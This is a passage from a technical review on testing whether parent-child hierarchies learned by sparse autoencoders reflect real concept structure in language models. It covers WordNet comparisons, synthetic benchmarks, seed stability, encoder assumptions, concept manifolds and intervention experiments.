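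These matches are good evidence that an SAE can learn general categories without labels. Some are easier to achieve than they sound, since "whale" contains only two ImageNet classes, the killer whale and the grey whale. Coverage can also be too harsh. If a latent fired on all 59 bird classes and one kind of aeroplane, the smallest category containing them all would include most of ImageNet, and coverage would fall from 100% to about 6%. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend reading the two measures together.

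Like the tests that Peng and colleagues ran with cities and species, neither measure tests the links between latents.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, used WordNet to test a theory about when a dictionary should prefer one latent for a whole family, such as "fruit", to separate latents for apples and pears. (They call this "absorption" too, though here the general latent replaces the specific ones.) Suppose $k$ members of the family are active at once, each with its own refinement of strength $\alpha$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single shared latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is cheaper when

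$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this threshold is 0.5 for two active members and 0.33 for four. If only one member is ever active, the shared latent is never the better option.

The researchers then examined public SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. For each WordNet family, they measured how much better the dictionary's directions matched the parent than the children, and compared this gap with the theory's prediction. They chose the measure using 50 families and tested it unchanged on new ones. Controlling for family size, the rank correlations with the predicted order were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Random groups of siblings didn't reproduce these correlations.

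This is evidence that the dictionaries reflect real WordNet families. It is weaker evidence of a distinction between parents and children, because adding a child's direction to the model's activations raised the parent category's score as much as adding the parent's direction did. The researchers originally planned to score individual latents on individual inputs, and developed this measure only after family size dominated those scores.

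### The closest test on text

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, compared human and learned hierarchies in both directions. They ran 168,964 tokens from Gemma 2-2B's vocabulary through 36 SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents each. Each token came at the end of a short prompt about first letters.

They started with pairs of human categories, one inside the other. Most were spellings, such as "starts with st" inside "starts with s", and a few were word lists, such as weekdays inside time. For each category, they picked the latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens and on the fewest tokens overall. A pair stayed nested if at least 70% of the smaller category's latent lay inside the larger category's latent. Over all 36 SAEs, the outcomes were:

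| Outcome | All pairs | Word lists inside groups | Random subsets of those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still nested | 0.8% | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| Both have the same latent | 39.4% | 20.7% | 79.0% |
| Neither latent lies inside the other | 29.3% | 59.8% | 13.4% |
| The larger category has no selective latent | 30.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Order reversed | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The 0.8% figure is mostly about spelling. Word lists did better, but most had their own latent outside their group's latent. Random subsets of the same size usually shared their group's latent, so small category size alone doesn't explain this. However, there were only 11 of these pairs per SAE, and a prompt about first letters may not bring out a word's meaning as ordinary text would.

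Zhang and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting with the latents. They linked each latent, the child, to a parent, the smallest latent that contained at least 70% of the child's tokens. A language model wrote a short rule for each parent and child, and they tested both rules on new tokens. A link passed if the child's tokens fit the parent's rule and the parent's other tokens did not fit the child's rule.

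When the parent fired on fewer than 1% of tokens, 70% of the links passed. For example, a latent for news media was the parent of latents for Reuters and CNN. When the parent fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% passed. Randomly chosen parents of the same size never passed. Each rate comes from about 40 links, but the difference is large. It is also easy to use, since anyone can check how often a parent fires. However, 87% of the children had a parent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, so by these rates only about one link in ten would pass overall.

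The study also shows how misleading coverage can be when dictionaries differ in sparsity. For three TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the averages over the 26 first letters were:

| L0 | Coverage of children by the parent | Share of the parent's firings on the right letter | Letters on which the parent usually fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 80% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 91% | 42% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 99% | 16% | 8.9 |

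Coverage is best at an L0 of 640, but at that level the parent latent for one letter fires on most words starting with any of about nine letters. Choosing a dictionary by coverage alone would therefore mean choosing the one with the least meaningful parents. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting L0 with any claim about a dictionary's structure.

Absorption may not involve a parent and a child. Of the 7,067 latents that absorbed part of a first letter, none was a special case of the letter's own latent. For example, the latent that absorbed many words starting with "st" also fired on "isStatic" and "RestController". It represents "st" anywhere in a word, which overlaps with "starts with s" but isn't a special case of it. If absorption of meanings works the same way, some parents that look incomplete may not be missing any children.

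### Synthetic trees

With artificial data, researchers know every feature and every link between features. The earlier tests used trees of about 20 features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a much larger benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It arranges 10,880 of the features into 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below the root, and each parent has four children. A child can fire only with its parent, siblings never fire together, and a child's strength scales with its parent's.

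The SAEs had 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of true features, because real dictionaries are probably smaller than the number of features in a model. A dictionary of this size has room for the 2,688 features in the top three levels of the trees, but only a fraction of the 8,192 at the bottom. Each latent was then matched to a true feature and scored on how well it detected that feature.

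Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionary sizes did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.97, so the SAEs missed some information that was present and easy to read. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the errors can't come from a failure of the linear representation hypothesis, a common explanation, because the hypothesis holds exactly in these data.

Matching pursuit recovered a tree of 20 features perfectly. On a larger tree, it gave the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the larger tree's features into fewer dimensions, the method's reconstruction improved but it recovered the features even less well. They conclude that it was fitting the accidental overlap between directions. A perfect result on a small tree is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a large one.

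Tests on synthetic data can show that a method fails even under favorable conditions, but passing them doesn't show that it works on a language model, because nobody knows how many features a model has, how deep its hierarchies go or how strongly its features overlap. The choice of synthetic tree also favors some designs. For example, a tree whose siblings never fire together suits an H-SAE, because an H-SAE allows only one active sub-latent per parent.

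The benchmark scores latents one at a time, so it doesn't measure how many of the true links a method finds. Researchers could extend it to do so, then check whether Grandien and colleagues' seven scores are higher for graphs with more correct links. Chanin has already used the same data to check several ordinary SAE benchmarks, comparing their scores with how well each SAE recovered the true features.

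### Human raters

Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to judge a learned graph directly. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 latents on CLIP's representations of small image patches. Using patches avoids some false links, such as one between cows and fields, which often appear in the same picture but rarely in the same patch. They showed pairs of linked latents to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with five raters for each of about 1,000 latents. The raters judged most pairs to be "mostly" or "fully" related.

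This shows that the links make sense to people, which none of the automatic scores can establish. But "related" is a weak standard for a hierarchy, because a dog and its leash are related, and so are two near-duplicates. The graph is also designed to include parts, such as a turtle's shell beneath the turtle, as well as is-a links.

Wittenmayer and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.5, instead of people to check the direction of the links. Its judgments matched the graph on about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure covers only pairs whose latents were consistent and related. If 70% of all links met that condition, about 56% of all links would be related and point the right way.

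Raters also see only the images that activate each latent most strongly. A latent that fires strongly on turtles and weakly on thousands of other things would look like a clean "turtle" latent, even though its weak activations could have created its links in the graph. *Tree SAE* reports one such case, in which a latent for time sits above one for political parties. Showing raters images from the whole range of activation strengths would make the test harder and more informative.

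## Whether a learned hierarchy can serve as ground truth

A learned hierarchy can score well on firing patterns and make sense to human raters, and still misdescribe the language model it came from. Going from "the method returned this tree" to "the model organizes concepts this way" takes four premises:

1. The latents match features that the model itself has.
2. Another training run would return the same tree.
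3. The structure comes from the model and not from the method.
4. The model uses the hierarchy to produce its output.

### Whether the latents are the model's features

A tree needs a settled list of nodes, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that an SAE can supply one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

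To test completeness, they used a method called stitching, which адds latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones trained on the same GPT-2 small activations and measures the change in reconstruction error. If an added latent lowers the error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error. A dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 such latents when compared with one of 768. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. A tree built from the smaller dictionary would therefore lack some concepts altogether, as well as finer versions of the ones it has.

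A meta-SAE can test whether latents are atomic by breaking each latent's direction into a few shared components. In one meta-SAE, the latent for Albert Einstein contained components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. The latent for "rugby" contained components for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. From the components' descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The Einstein latent therefore has about six candidate parents, including one based on spelling, and a method that allows only one parent per latent has to drop the others.

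But a hierarchy predicts that latents will break down like this. If the "corgi" direction is the "dog" direction plus a refinement, a meta-SAE should find "dog" inside it. The meta-SAE had 2,304 components for 49,152 latents, which leaves room for components that many latents share but not for a separate refinement for each latent. If the shared and unique parts were perpendicular and equally strong, the shared part would make up half of the squared length. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance, which fits that picture well enough. The dictionary also had only about 42 latents active per token, and on Peng and colleagues' account, allowing more would separate many of these compounds. Leask and colleagues themselves leave open whether canonical units exist. (Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem implies that they do, if a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis holds.)

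A more basic worry is that the latents might look just as meaningful if the model had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found near-normal interpretability scores for models with random weights. In one test, they randomized everything except the trained token embeddings, and in another they randomized the embeddings too. Scores stayed high in the larger models in both tests. They fell to about chance only when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. A consistent vector for each token therefore seems to be enough to produce latents that are easy to describe.

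However, the average score hides a real difference between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. This spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. A random network should not produce, for example, a "dog" latent that fires on "corgi", "puppy" and "kennel".

This makes random networks a useful control for hierarchies. With random weights and random embeddings, the vectors for "corgi" and "poodle" share only what the surrounding text contributes. If a method finds equally good links in a random network, its links are evidence about the text or the method. Some scores would always fail this control. For example, the activation coverage of a gated tree is 100% on any activations.

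Tang and colleagues show that an SAE can achieve low reconstruction error without recovering a single true feature, so low error doesn't establish that a learned hierarchy can serve as ground truth. In one of their examples, which has two features and two latents, training can get stuck with one latent that fires on both features and points halfway between them, and another that never fires. The gradient in this state is zero, so the weights stop changing. If the two features were "corgi" and "kettle", and a larger dictionary had a latent for each, the latent that fires on both would look like their parent.

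### Whether another run returns the same tree

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and matched their latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

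Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A tree built from one run will therefore lack sensible nodes that another run would produce. Overlap also fell with a larger dictionary or more active latents, which is a problem because those two changes seem to bring lost parents back.

A larger study is more reassuring. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one dictionary, they measured the share of the other dictionaries that had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. This share averaged about 75%, and most latents reappeared in either almost all of the other dictionaries or almost none. These dictionaries were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, which may explain part of the difference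 in results.

The latents that rarely reappeared also mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and removing them harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. This is encouraging for a hierarchy of meanings, because many of the unstable nodes represent fragments of spelling. General latents also fire more often than specific ones, so the top of a tree is probably more stable than the bottom.

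Both studies compare latents, and a link can recur only if the latents at both ends do. The table shows what the measured rates would imply if the latents in a hierarchy were typical:

| Share of latents that reappear | Both ends of a link, if independent | All four latents in a chain of three links | Possible range for one link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (GPT-2) | 56% | 32% | 50–75% |
| 42% (Pythia-160M) | 18% | 3% | 0–42% |
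| 30% (Llama 3 8B) | 9% | 0.8% | 0–30% |

The range in the last column depends on whether stable parents tend to have stable children. Even when the parent and child latents both reappear, the method may not link them again.

Grandien and colleagues come closer to testing links, because they trained each SAE design three times and built a graph from each run. The ordinary SAE's graphs averaged 3,011 links, with a standard deviation of 77. The researchers conclude from such counts that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process, but two graphs can have the same number of links without sharing any. Counts can also match because the designer fixed them, as with the 361 groups of 16 children in every run of Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE.

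A direct test would be to match the latents of two runs and count how many links from the first also appear in the second. The baseline would be the same count after shuffling the links among latents that fire about equally often.

That test might be too strict. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs span much the same region of the activation space, even though their individual directions differ. For example, one run might divide dogs by size and another by the work people bred them for, with both sets of children covering the same region. Comparing the regions that each parent's children span would detect this agreement. If only the regions recur, the parent is a finding about the model, but its particular children depend on the training run.

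### What the method assumes

A result can be stable across runs because all the runs share an assumption. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of SAE can only isolate concepts of a certain shape. A latent with a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. A TopK encoder suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of latents.

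Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse dictionaries on clusters of points standing in for concepts. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but no more than 0.5 for one that no flat boundary could separate. Their own design, SpaDE, scores each latent by how close the activation vector is to a learned point, and it reached 1 on both clusters. They list hierarchical categories among the concepts that may need more flexible boundaries. However, their experiments used only mutually exclusive concepts, so they did not test a parent concept and its child, which always overlap.

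Here is a made-up example of how the encoder could create a hierarchy. Suppose a model represents "warm", "hot" and "boiling" as strengths of 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A flat boundary that lets in "hot" also lets in "boiling". Three latents with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 would behave as follows, compared with latents that fire near a learned point:

| Text about | Strength | Threshold latents active | Distance latents active |
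|---|---|---|---|
| Warm water | 1 | First | "Warm" |
| Hot water | 2 | First and second | "Hot" |
| Boiling water | 3 | All three | "Boiling" |

The threshold latents form a chain of three levels with 100% coverage, in which "boiling" sits beneath "hot" and "hot" beneath "warm". The distance latents are three separate concepts that never fire together. Both describe the same activations. (An ordinary SAE would need only one latent for a perfectly straight scale, but scales in real models often curve.)

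The problem is older than SAEs. Disentanglement is the attempt to recover the separate factors behind a data set, such as the shape and color of the objects in a set of pictures. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without labels unless one makes assumptions about both the models and the data. A simple case shows why. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent factors that follow the same bell curve, and define

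$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Then $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so no amount of data can show which pair is the real one. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the work, also reports that different disentanglement scores sometimes identify different representations as disentangled.

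SAEs avoid the problem in this example by assuming sparsity. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are usually zero and rarely occur together, describing an input with $u$ and $v$ takes two active latents instead of one, so training favors the original factors. For a parent and child, however, training favors the wrong code, because an absorbing code is sparser than a faithful one. Any method that keeps "dog" active on corgis needs a further assumption, such as nested sizes, gates or a fixed number of children. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds information more directly by tying some latents to directions known in advance. This improves recovery, but if those directions come from labels, the method is no longer fully unsupervised.

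These assumptions matter in practice. Grandien and colleagues tested several SAE designs on the same CLIP embeddings and got graphs of very different sizes and depths. The designs differed in much the same way on DINOv2 and Gemma 4. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulties come mainly from how people train SAEs, not from the embeddings. The distance measure matters too, since Muchane and colleagues had to whiten Gemma's unembeddings to get meaningful latents from them.

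The model may still contribute to the learned hierarchy. A link that appears under several different assumptions is better evidence of this than one that appears only with a particular design. Matryoshka SAEs and Tree SAEs train on nearly the same nested loss, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and an ordinary SAE.

### Concepts that no tree describes

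Some concepts are clearly not structured as a tree. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined curved shapes, or manifolds, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week lie on a ring. Colors lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the center of one value to the center of the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. So the model's output depends on position along these shapes, which is more than has been shown for most learned trees.

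A tree can't represent a ring, such as the days of the week, without separating some neighbors. If the top split puts Monday to Friday in one branch and the weekend in the other, it separates Friday from Saturday and Sunday from Monday. Any other split into two runs of consecutive days would also separate two pairs of neighbors.

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can represent such a shape. In capture, the same small group of latents fires everywhere on the shape, and their activation strengths encode the position. In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the shape. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap. On artificial data with known shapes, capture worked best with about four active latents. Shattering occurred with fewer active latents and dilution with more. Real SAEs showed a mix of the three, mostly dilution.

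Dilution could easily produce a false hierarchy. Suppose one latent covers Monday to Wednesday and another covers only Tuesday. Coverage is 100%, so the second looks like a child of the first. With another seed, the wider latent might cover Tuesday to Thursday, and Tuesday would get a different parent. Bhalla and colleagues argue that such geometry can explain why SAEs vary between runs, since a curve can be divided in many equally valid ways.

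Kinds of animal may be structured differently from days of the week, which form a ring. The WordNet tests suggest that members of many categories share a component, to which each member adds its own. The two structures can also combine, since "month" can be a real parent even if its twelve children form a ring. So it makes sense to check each family of latents separately.

*Tree SAE* takes the activation vectors on which a parent's children fire and plots them along the two directions in which they vary most. Separate clusters would support treating the children as distinct concepts, while a continuous band would suggest that they are pieces of a curve. In two of the three families shown, the children's encoder directions pointed towards their own clusters. In the third, one pointed the opposite way, which may only mean that two dimensions were too few to separate the children.

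Firing patterns alone can't show whether latents form a tree or belong to the same shape. Bhalla and colleagues found groups of latents belonging to the same shape by looking for those that fire together more or less often than chance predicts. Siblings in a good tree also fire together less often than chance predicts, so that pattern fits both structures.

### Changing a parent inside the model

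A model can contain a structure without using it. In Qwen3 14B, Sakata and colleagues could usually read an organism's parent category from the activations, but editing the category rarely changed the model's answer. Evidence for the fourth premise has to come from interventions, in which researchers change a latent's contribution and observe what the model does.

Two earlier results come close to testing a learned hierarchy by intervention. Chanin and colleagues removed a parent's direction from the latent for "short", but that parent represented spelling, and they used labels to find the latents. In the WordNet study by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, adding a child's direction raised the parent category's score as much as adding the parent's own direction, so the intervention did not distinguish the two. The main experiments in *Tree SAE* measure the firing and direction of latents, but don't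 increase or decrease the activation of individual parents or children.

The best template comes from Sakata and colleagues, although they derived their directions from labelled pairs rather than a dictionary. In one successful case, they edited the model's representation of Tiberias to change its country from Israel to Morocco. The model then also rated Northern Africa above Western Asia as its region, and Africa above Asia as its continent.

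The paper compares its method with simpler ways of making the same edit. For edits meant to change only a place's country, the crudest method, averaging the children's vectors, was the best at leaving the region and continent unchanged, at 87%. But for edits meant to move a place to another continent, it changed the country only 12% of the time, compared with 30% for the paper's method. A convincing test therefore has to check predictions about what changes as well as what stays the same.

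The is-a relation provides such predictions, because a child inherits what is true of its parent. Suppose a dictionary has linked "corgi" to "dog", and the text is about a corgi:

| Edit | If the model uses "dog" as a parent | If "corgi" carries everything itself |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "dog" | The model forgets that the animal barks but still expects short legs | Nothing changes |
| Replace "dog" with "cat" | The model expects meowing and short legs | Nothing changes |
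| Remove "corgi" | The model still expects barking but not short legs | The model expects neither |

The second edit should also work on poodles and on breeds that were not used to choose the latents. One necessary control is a random direction of the same length. Another is a latent that often fires with "corgi" for a different reason, such as "British royal family". Removing that latent should not affect barking.

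In gated designs such as the Tree SAE and the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues, setting the parent to zero also switches off its children. An experimenter who did this would see facts about corgis disappear along with facts about dogs, and could mistake an effect of the dictionary's architecture for the model's own organization. Subtracting only the parent's contribution from the original activation vector is safer because it leaves the rest in place, including the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

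If the predictions in the middle column held, they would show that the model relies on a shared "dog" component for many breeds, but not that it moves up the hierarchy one level at a time. Sakata and colleagues' experiments suggest that it doesn't always do so, since the continent changed more often than the country.

A failed edit would be harder to interpret. A later layer might recompute "dog" from the word "corgi", which is a reason to edit every layer, as Sakata and colleagues did. Bhalla and colleagues also point out that if the concept lies on a curve, pushing along a single latent can take the activation off that curve. A successful edit supports only one link, so a claim about a whole tree would require testing a random sample of its links and reporting the share of successes.

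### Using a tree without trusting it

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activation space, and suggest dividing the resulting categories into smaller ones. On this view, a learned tree is an index that only has to help people find things. For example, one tree in *Tree SAE* has a branch for company names with finer divisions beneath it. Someone looking for latents about companies can open that branch instead of searching through 24,576 latents. Leask and colleagues take a similar view of dictionary size and advise trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

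The checks a hierarchy needs depend on its use. For browsing, Grandien and colleagues care most about whether the latents mean something, whether children are more specific than their parents, and whether siblings belong together. For steering, the parent and child also need consistent strengths, but this is worth checking only after establishing that the two make sense.

A learned link can also be a hypothesis. A surprising one, such as political parties beneath words for time, is worth investigating even though it will often turn out to be a mistake. A user can run the following checks, roughly in order of cost:

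1. Read texts on which the child fires and see how strongly the parent fires on them. In the politics example, the parent was only weakly active, which gives the mistake away.
2. Check how often the parent fires overall. In the tests on text by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, few links survived when the parent fired on more than 10% of tokens.
3. Train again with different seeds and see whether the link returns.
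4. Run the same method on a copy of the model with random weights, and discard any kind of link that does equally well there.
5. Intervene on the parent and child.

The first two checks require no new training and are enough for browsing. Anyone who wants a tree that holds up across training runs could also start from more stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. They did not build a hierarchy from this dictionary, but the nodes of such a hierarchy would be less likely to disappear in the next run. Steering requires the fifth check on the latents involved, and a claim about how the model organizes its concepts requires all five.
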